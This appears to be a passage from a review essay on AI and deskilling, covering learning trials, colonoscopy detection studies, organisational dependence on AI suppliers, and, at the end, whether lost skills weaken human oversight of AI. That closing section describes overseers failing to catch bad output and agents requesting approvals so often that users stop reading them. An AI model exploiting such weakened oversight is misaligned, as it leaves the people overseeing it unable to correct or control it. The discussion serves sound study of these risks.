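In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. According to Fan, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more, and its users showed no detectable deficit in the exam. (The 17% here is relative to the control group's score, whereas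 the gap in Shen and Tamkin's study was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score.) Because the versions were assigned at random, this trial is better evidence than the screen recordings that the form of help matters.

Few researchers have checked whether such losses last. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human competence, notes that most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks. The review describes one exception, an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 participants. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

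Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI during a study session did better on a test taken afterwards without AI than students who had studied without it. The extra gain was about a quarter of what students gained from the session without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of the gain may be spurious, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding those who admitted doing so reduces the effect to a modest 0.15 standard deviations.

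The results conflict less than they seem to. Across the trials that Fan reviews, people who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned, and people who had the AI produce the answer or the text tended not to. Fan adds that researchers have randomised which tool people get but never how much of the thinking they do themselves, so it remains unproved that doing more of the thinking explains the difference. For example, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for it.

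Outside experiments, most people choose how to use AI, and many choose the quick way. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the consequences in ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but this is harder to do with exercises that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were using chatbots to get through their work, the time they spent on word problems should have dropped relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

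Over the next eleven quarters, the relative drop in response times reached 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. There was no change among the youngest pupils, who probably have less freedom to use a chatbot. Better teaching or more efficient students could also have explained the faster work, so the researchers looked at a placement test that colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others don't, and response times on word problems fell only among the unsupervised students.

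For supervised students, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, equivalent to a drop from 60% correct to about 53%. For unsupervised students, those odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or in the ability of new students would have moved both groups in the same direction, and it is hard to think of anything except AI that would have moved them in opposite directions.

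The estimated drop among supervised students is much less precise than the size of the platform suggests. It rests on 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI and could not follow individual students from their homework to the test. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Even so, the study is the best sign so far that the pattern in Bastani's classrooms also occurs outside experiments.

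### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Doctors perform most screening colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge a doctor partly by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a fall in the rate is a reason to worry about patients' health.

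*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed an AI detection aid in late 2021. The aid was on some days and off others, following a random schedule, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience. Their detection rate without the aid fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

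The aid was available on randomly chosen days, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its installation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections that followed the study's publication. The patients in the two periods differed, there were only 19 doctors, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Also, neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas declined significantly, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

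Some of these objections are stronger than others. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The flat figure for advanced adenomas is a stronger objection, since these are the growths most likely to become cancer, and it suggests that if the doctors were missing more, they were mostly missing small growths. The study also had no comparison group of clinics without the aid, so it can't rule out that some other change at the clinics that winter caused the decline.

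*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal for others to test. The Polish researchers have also described their work as generating a hypothesis.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, planned in advance, of 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each of 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The order was not random, so this was not a randomised trial either. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

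| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked unassisted | Before the aid arrived, and on "off" days while it was in use | Before the aid arrived, and after its removal |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unassisted detection, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9%, 36.3% |
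| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something afterwards. The average detection rate among the less experienced doctors rose mostly because three of them, all with low rates, did very few procedures in the last phase. The rise almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors.

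For deskilling, the six experienced doctors are the fairest comparison with Poland. Their detection rate started at 28.3% and hardly changed, but the interval around the change is wide, from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as Poland's six points, but not against a loss half that size. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better, which is about what chance alone would produce.

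The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors judged by eye to be 5 mm or larger, whether or not they were adenomas. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, the same problem might not have shown up in the Norwegian count.

The timing of the tests may explain more. Researchers in Poland tested doctors who were still using the aid on other days, while those in Norway tested doctors after the aid had been removed. The experienced doctors' last unassisted procedures in Norway came on average about four months after their assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after the aid is removed.

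Disuse also seems a poor explanation for such a quick decline, because the doctors were still getting plenty of unassisted practice, on top of decades of it. Of the diagnostic colonoscopies that the Polish researchers counted after installation, doctors used the aid in 734 and worked without it in 648. A change in attention fits better. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when an aid was running. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may keep waiting for a while when it is off. That habit would harm patients examined without the software just as much as a lost skill would, but it should be far easier to reverse.

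The Norwegian study may also have been a weak test. The aid did not help the experienced doctors, who found polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies while using it, slightly fewer than before. Perhaps they mostly ignored it, and without any benefit they had little reason to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid on, then kept none of the gain without it. They seem not to have learned from the aid, but using it doesn't seem to have reduced their skill either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better in independent colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

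### When is a lost skill a harm?

Even if the Polish result is right, the skill the doctors lost may not matter as long as they still have the AI aid. Pocket calculators similarly made people worse at long division, and few people mind.

The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that if you still need a skill, whoever judges your work will make you build it, and if you don't need it, losing it does you no harm. The harm arises in a third case, when someone still needs the skill but nothing makes them notice until it is too late to learn. On this view, the school or employer that hid the need is at fault, not the AI.

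This is a good account of what makes deskilling harmful, but the third case is less of an exception than it sounds, because AI tools hide the need for a skill so well. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment handed in working games, and the unsupervised students on ALEKS got more answers right than ever. A doctor with a detection aid doesn't notice the need for the skill on any day the aid works.

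van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the Polish paper, prefer to speak of *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame might spend the time on exposing more of the bowel wall, or on deciding which growths matter. They say that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the human abilities they need for times when the software is absent or misleading. It is a reasonable view, but if reallocation explains the Polish figures, the doctors ought to have improved at something, and nobody has shown that they did.

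How far the loss spreads also matters. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish particular skills, which may well decay when people hand them over to AI, from basic cognitive abilities, which seem to resist change. They point to research on brain training, where people improve at the exercises they practise and at little else. If so, giving up practice at a task should do little harm to other abilities. A doctor who relies on a detection aid may become worse at spotting adenomas, but there is no good reason to expect a decline in reasoning or memory. Liu and colleagues tested persistence only on the same kind of problem people had just done with AI, so their results don't show whether the effect spreads to other kinds of task, which would be more worrying.

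Some narrow skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, so skipping fractions is different from using a calculator for long division. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) generalises the point. It accepts using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay, on the grounds that some skills are fundamental. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues examine the calculator comparison at length and accept it only as a useful starting point.

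Using a chatbot differs from using a calculator mainly in how much of the task the person hands over. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply by what and whether the answer makes sense, while someone who pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot doesn't have to do either. Rismanchian and colleagues borrow the phrase *cognitive surrender* to distinguish this from ordinary offloading. An experienced engineer who delegates routine code may be offloading, while a beginner who types the same request is surrendering.

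Acquiring a skill is often not a matter of personal choice, though much of this debate treats it as one. A trainee who wants to learn to search a bowel unaided can't do so if every room has the AI aid switched on and the day's schedule assumes its use. If older colleagues have lost the skill as well, nobody is left to teach it. Each of these people may have behaved sensibly, yet the profession can still end up with nowhere to learn the skill. Advising individuals to use AI more thoughtfully would do little to prevent this.

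### How often must the tool be missing?

For a skill that matters only when the tool is absent, we can work out how often the tool would have to be absent for patients to lose overall. Let u₀ be the doctors' unassisted detection rate before the aid arrived, u₁ their unassisted rate afterwards, and *a* their rate with the aid. If a share *p* of colonoscopies takes place without the aid, the average detection rate is (1 − p)a + pu₁. Patients as a group are no better or worse off than before when this equals u₀, which gives

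p = (a − u₀) / (a − u₁).

The top of the fraction is what the aid adds, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss of unassisted skill.

In the Polish study, u₀ = 28.4 and u₁ = 22.4. Estimates of the gain vary widely. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 1,058 patients in which detection rose from 20.3% to 29.1%, or 8.8 points. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a smaller rise in routine practice at a Chinese hospital, from 27.31% to 29.49%, or about 2.2 points. The break-even share is 8.8 / 14.8, or 59%, with the larger gain and 2.2 / 8.2, or 27%, with the smaller.

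The size of the loss is just as uncertain, so it is worth repeating the sum for both ends of the Polish confidence interval.

| Gain from the aid | Loss of 1.6 points | Loss of 6.0 points | Loss of 10.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 points | 85% | 59% | 46% |
| 2.2 points | 58% | 27% | 17% |

Doctors in the Polish clinics worked without the aid in about 47% of the colonoscopies counted after it was installed. By the central estimates, the clinics' patients were better off overall if the aid added 8.8 points and worse off if it added 2.2.

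Most hospitals that buy such an aid would leave it on, so they would be without it only during outages. Suppose it fails for one week a year, so that *p* is about 2%. Even if the doctors had lost all their unassisted skill and found nothing that week, the break-even share would be 7% with the smaller gain and 24% with the larger, both above 2%. Brief outages therefore can't make a useful detection aid harmful on average, however bad the deskilling.

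The calculation assumes that the aid is useful. The aid gave Norway's experienced doctors no benefit, and with no gain the break-even share is zero, so any loss of skill leaves patients worse off. The randomised trials may also overstate the aid's benefit. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers point out that doctors in a trial's control group may already have lost some skill from using the aid on other patients. If they had lost the full six points, an apparent gain of 8.8 points would really be 2.8, and the break-even share would fall from 59% to 32%.

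The value of u₁ can also vary. The 22.4% comes from doctors who still worked unassisted about half the time. The rate might be lower for doctors who almost never work unassisted, and trainees who have never worked unassisted have no u₀ for comparison. The calculation also counts every adenoma equally, although Zhang and colleagues found that the aid mainly helped doctors find tiny ones and made no significant difference to detection of advanced ones.

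An average can also hide a period of worse care. If a hospital gives up the aid for good, because the supplier closes or the price doubles, its doctors will treat every patient at u₁ until their skill returns. The Norwegian result suggests that experienced doctors might need only a few months to recover it. A doctor who had trained entirely with the aid would have to learn the skill for the first time while treating patients without it.

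## How organisations come to depend on AI systems, and how that fails

Institutional dependence can be harder to undo than a doctor's loss of skill, because the organisation may also have changed its staff, procedures and records. In the best-documented case, an accounting firm's staff found after seven years with an automated tool that they could no longer do a task they were legally responsible for. A different problem arose in 2026, when some customers suddenly lost suppliers whose products worked well. Those losses seem to have done less damage than some of the people involved expected, partly because other AI systems were available.

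### How dependence builds up

Dependence normally starts with a good decision. Suppose the insurer buys a tool that sorts claims in minutes and makes fewer mistakes than its staff. The insurer could easily go back at this stage, because the people who sorted claims by hand last month could do it again next month.

The insurer then saves money by not replacing the sorters who leave, which is often why a firm buys such a tool. It also stops training new sorters, because they have nothing to practise on. The insurer can still reverse the choice, but it would now have to hire people and wait for them to learn. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, describes a similar effect among programmers. AI lets senior engineers work faster, but juniors lose the chance to learn by working alongside them.

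Next, the insurer rebuilds its work around the tool. It redesigns the claim form, drops the fields that only a human reader needed, and stores the results in the supplier's format. Other departments start using the tool's categories in their own reports, and staff write instructions and automated workflows that suit one model. Returning to the old process would now take a budget and a timetable, but it is feasible as long as somebody remembers how that process worked.

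Those people eventually leave too. Much of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, which they use but have never written down and might struggle to explain, such as which garages inflate their repair bills or which odd-looking claims are usually honest. Once the last of them retires, the insurer may not be able to hire anyone with the same knowledge, especially if its competitors have bought similar tools. This step is the hardest to reverse, and it is easy to miss because claims are still handled on time.

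Each step has made leaving more expensive, and by then the supplier can raise its prices to match. The insurer could have protected itself cheaply in the first year by paying a few people to keep their skills in practice, but it had no obvious reason to do so at the time.

An organisation can depend on an AI tool, on the tool's supplier, or on the government of the supplier's country. If an insurer could switch to a rival's product within a week but couldn't sort claims by hand, it depends on the tool but not on the supplier. If only one company's product can read its records, it depends on the supplier as well. If all the suitable products come from one country, it also depends on that country's government, which may forbid their sale. Adding a second supplier doesn't help an office that needs to work without AI, and it may not help a British office if both suppliers are American and the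 US government restricts them.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm lost its skill in fixed asset accounting, which means tracking how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. In the firm's country, the tax rules and the accounting rules give different figures for this loss. If nobody reconciles the figures, the differences pile up over the years and become hard to trace.

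The firm's accountants did most of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought software that calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. Errors had been frequent, but now they largely disappeared, and so did the tax office's questions about them. The accountants soon stopped checking the reports before submitting them. One recalled that there had been no danger in relying on the software, because it worked.

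The firm had taken some precautions. The software could display the reasoning behind its figures, and the firm assigned one accountant to attend the vendor's training and pass on what they learned. But managers didn't require the others to attend outside training, only encouraged it, and nobody tested their skills. One accountant admitted to tuning out during the internal sessions. The staff also rarely opened the software's explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that having the explanations available encouraged people to rely on the software, because they could always look up the reasoning.

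In 2015 senior managers scrapped the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, and the accountant responsible for keeping up the expertise left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of figures, because the remaining accountants didn't know the old software had done this. The firm had to call in consultants from the vendor it had dropped, and one client asked how it could still trust the firm's figures.

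The accountants recovered the skill by studying old client files, working out the software's logic from its spreadsheets, and reading the manual and the tax law. Managers made training compulsory and had the staff write down what they learned. By mid-2017, roughly two years after they stopped using the software, their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a case of "shifting the burden", a pattern from system dynamics, the study of feedback loops in organisations. People can make a tedious task easier by getting better at it, which is slow, or by giving it to software, which works at once. Using the software undermines the slower solution, because people who practise less find the task harder to do alone and so have more reason to keep relying on the software. A similar loop affects management, since good results make it seem pointless to enforce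 training. Neither loop causes visible trouble until the software goes away.

This case differs from the insurer's because the loss didn't depend on cutting staff. The firm used the time it saved for other work, and several of the same accountants still worked there in 2015. Two of them had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of the task, so this was partly never-skilling. A manager who judged the firm's fallback capacity by counting its accountants would have badly overestimated it.

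The study is limited as evidence. It rests on 25 interviews with 16 people, who were mostly recalling past events, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. The researchers came across the problem by chance during a broader project on automation, so the case can't show how common it is. The software also seems to have followed rules written by its makers, so it counts as AI only under a broad definition. But the most relevant similarity to a good AI tool is that it did the work well enough for people to stop thinking about it.

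### Output that nobody checks

An institution can also fail by continuing to use a system that works badly, as Australia's welfare agency did with the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. The agency compared the income that people had reported with their tax records. Where the two differed, the system could divide a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and treat the average as what the person had earned in each one.

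Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, so averaging their annual income across fortnights was a serious mistake. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while out of work, and the system would calculate a debt they didn't owe. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but the scheme left recipients to prove the debt wrong. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

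Robodebt matched two sets of records and took an average, so it did not involve AI in any useful sense. It is relevant because the agency removed the human check that would have caught the error, then sent out demands far faster than staff could have examined them. The agency could have gone back to investigating cases by hand if it had accepted doing fewer of them, but the people in charge didn't want to stop, so this was not mainly a case of dependence. The risk profiles behind the Dutch tax authority's false fraud accusations were closer to AI.

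One example that certainly involves AI is the software some hospitals use to score patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites an outside test of one such model, already in clinical use, which found an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At 0.63, the model ranks the wrong patient higher in about 37 of every 100 such pairs.

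According to Sánchez, nobody had noticed during routine use that the model's scores had drifted out of line with what happened to patients. A doctor at the bedside can see that a particular alert is wrong, but to discover that the scores are unreliable across thousands of patients, someone has to compare them with the outcomes. The finding comes from a single validation study, and poor scores don't prove that the hospital's doctors had become worse at recognising sepsis without them. The hospital could presumably have switched the model off at any time, but it had no reason to until someone checked the scores.

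### The Pentagon changes supplier

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 removing a supplier that its staff had come to rely on. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Until shortly before the two fell out over contract terms, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use the software for any lawful purpose. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its software.

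Two weeks later, a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times (2026) described how this was going. Some staff had gone back to searching large sets of data with Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built. Maven, a platform made by the company Palantir for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, contained instructions and workflows written with Claude's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. One contractor thought that recertifying the affected systems could take months, and the head of another company said 12 to 18 months for a system that replaced an old one. Some staff were delaying on purpose in the hope that the dispute would end. (Whether such reluctance would also make it hard to stop a dangerous AI system is a separate question.)

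Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could swap one model for another within minutes, but that retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer.

The department finished about a month late. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC story published in early October, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has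 replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Neither man is a neutral witness, since Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven to the Pentagon. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Nobody has published figures on how much work the military lost during the switch. Still, it is fairly clear that a very large organisation with strict security rules replaced its main AI supplier in about seven months.

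The Pentagon could do this because other companies had comparable models and wanted the contract. Michael himself said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. But because the Pentagon replaced AI with other AI, the episode reveals little about whether its staff could manage without any. They may even be growing more dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff are no longer allowed to bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once.

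### A government cuts off supply

Anthropic's other customers had a few hours' notice, compared with six months for the Pentagon's staff. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). It had no easy way to restrict access by nationality alone (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

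Buying access through another company gave no protection. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners by 30 June, and that the models returned on 1 July.

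The order shows how customers can depend on their supplier's government. A London firm that used Fable had no dispute with Anthropic or the US government, and Anthropic wanted to keep serving it. The firm still lost access overnight and did not regain it for 19 days, and no clause in its contract could have prevented that. A second American supplier would have been an adequate backup this time because the order named only one company, but it might not have been if the order had covered every model above a certain level of ability.

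There is little evidence of what customers did during those 19 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among technology and security companies. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many companies with access were using it to look for weaknesses in software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt would cut this testing short. More than a hundred executives, some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. The article doesn't mention any customer that had to stop its ordinary work, but a single article from four days into the suspension is weak evidence that none did.

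Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. The two withdrawn models had been on sale for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have cut staff or rebuilt procedures around them. Their customers were in the same position as the insurer in its first month with the tool. We can therefore learn from the suspension how quickly a government can cut off supply, but little about how much harm that would do to an institution that had used the same model for years.

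Firms can protect themselves against this kind of order by using an *open-weight model*. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Neither the developer nor its government can then switch off a copy on someone else's computers. However, many of the cheapest good open-weight models are Chinese, and in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned American companies against adopting them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their argument that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

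The chairmen compare the models to network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. According to the foreword from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Congress's intelligence specialists warned about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to have it removed.

The comparison with Huawei is loose because carriers had to replace physical machinery to remove its equipment, whereas a company can replace a model by changing software. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees examined, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the models run on the infrastructure of US-based providers and that Airbnb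 had not paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore can't cut off the copies Airbnb already has or raise their price. Airbnb would need to customise and test a replacement, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that this is more likely to take months than years.

Several years is more believable for the whole economy. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of the use is hard to track, and a company can't remove a model if it doesn't know that one of its software vendors has built it into a product. Users may also want the next version, which the developer could withhold or charge for. The committee calls the free distribution of these models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence and thinks that China has already begun to make money from it. It also worries that the models may have security flaws that ordinary testing would miss. If they do, the danger to Airbnb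 would be that it couldn't remove the model fast enough, rather than that China could switch it off.

### Failing together

Whether a tool that fails on 1% of days is tolerable depends partly on who else is using it. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each have an AI system for reading scans, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it will never happen. If all ten use one supplier whose service fails everywhere at once, they all lose their systems together on 1% of days, or between three and four days a year.

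The average hospital loses the same amount of service in both cases. The cases differ because a hospital with a broken system can usually send urgent scans to a neighbour with a working one. With independent systems, three or more of the ten hospitals would be down together only about once in 24 years.

Even with ten different suppliers, the failures aren't independent if the suppliers rely on the same infrastructure, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did when they failed on the same day. Suppose the ten hospitals' suppliers all rent computers from one cloud provider, which fails on 0.1% of days, and other faults bring each hospital's total failure rate back up to 1% of days.

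| | Independent systems | Ten suppliers, one cloud provider | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost per hospital each year | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Days a year with three or more hospitals down | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.65 |
| Days a year with all ten down | effectively none | 0.37 | 3.65 |

The cloud provider causes only a tenth of each hospital's lost days, but almost every day on which all ten hospitals fail. A health authority that counted its hospitals' suppliers would find ten and think the region was safe, even though all ten hospitals depend on the same cloud provider.

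A shared supplier could still be the better choice if it were much more reliable. How much more depends on how the harm grows as more hospitals fail together. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down, so that ten simultaneous failures do a hundred times as much harm as one. If *n* hospitals have independent systems that each fail with probability *p* on a given day, the expected daily harm is np(1 − p) + n²p², which is 0.109 for ten hospitals and a 1% failure rate. With a single supplier that fails with probability *s*, the expected harm is n²s, or 100*s*. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.11%, so the shared supplier would have to fail about a ninth as often. A large technology company might well be that much more reliable than ten small ones. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability would justify sharing.

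The square is arbitrary, and real figures would depend on the neighbours' spare capacity. Staff who can still read scans unaided would change the calculation more than a second supplier, because such staff reduce the harm of a failure whatever its cause.

### Is AI different from electricity?

Hospitals depend on electricity, banks have run for decades on software that few of their staff understand, and small firms leave their tax returns to outside accountants. Most of this dependence is sensible, and an insurer that insisted on keeping every skill in-house would soon be too expensive to compete. Institutional dependence isn't harmful in itself, and AI won't necessarily create a worse kind.

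Dependence on electricity is easier to manage than dependence on AI. People notice at once when the power goes off, whereas the sepsis model kept producing scores. Any suitable generator can replace the grid, but AI models are not fully interchangeable, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven when it changed models. Hospitals keep generators because they have long known that power cuts happen, but few have a backup for an AI system they bought last year.

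Outside experts are a closer comparison, because a client who relies on an accountant hands over judgement as well as labour. But if thousands of firms use the same model to prepare their accounts, an error in the model can appear in all those accounts at once, which is unlikely when the firms use many different accountants. A client can also usually ask an accountant to explain an unusual figure and hold the accountant responsible if it proves wrong. Both are harder with a model, although suppliers could accept liability by contract.

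The comparison with ordinary software is the hardest to answer, because ordinary software was enough to make the accounting firm lose its skill. AI can also take over work that nobody has managed to reduce to rules, such as judging whether a claim looks honest, and this makes the lost skill harder to recover. The accountants relearned their task by reading the software's manual and working backwards from its spreadsheets, which was possible because the software followed written rules. A language model that sorts claims has no such rulebook for the insurer's staff to study.

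In another respect, AI is easier to replace than older software. People instruct language models in ordinary words, so a rival model can often take over with modest changes, and AI can help programmers rewrite the rest. A specialised accounting package from 2008 might have been harder to leave than any chatbot is now. AI therefore seems likely to make organisations less dependent on particular suppliers but more dependent on having some AI system.

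That combination is easy to misjudge, because the easiest protection for managers to buy is a second supplier. The insurer could sign a contract for a backup model this month and test it next week. To be able to sort claims without any model, it would have to pay several people to stay in practice every year, a cost that competitors without such staff would avoid.

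## Do lost skills and dependence weaken human control of AI?

Someone who holds the catastrophic conception of AI safety can treat a missed cancer as a problem for medicine, but would still have to treat a loss of human control over AI as a safety problem. Deskilling could contribute to that loss if it left people unable to tell when an AI system had gone wrong, as could institutional dependence if it made them slow to switch the system off. There is good evidence that people often check AI output badly. It is much less clear that lost skill is the cause, and there is hardly any evidence on whether dependence delays a shutdown.

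### The oversight argument

The argument linking lost skill to loss of control goes like this:

1. People can control an AI system only if some of them can recognise when its output is bad.
2. Recognising bad output takes skill, which people keep up through practice.
3. AI takes over the work that gave them the practice.
4. So the more people rely on AI, the worse they become at checking it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They worry mainly about AI agents, which act faster than a person can follow and ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. They also suggest that overseers who approve bad work may be teaching later models to produce more of it, because developers train models partly on human feedback.

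*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about operators of industrial plants, long before language models. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. An operator who only watches loses the fine control that comes from practice, and may be no better than a beginner when the machine fails. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

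Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask operators to judge a machine that their employer installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

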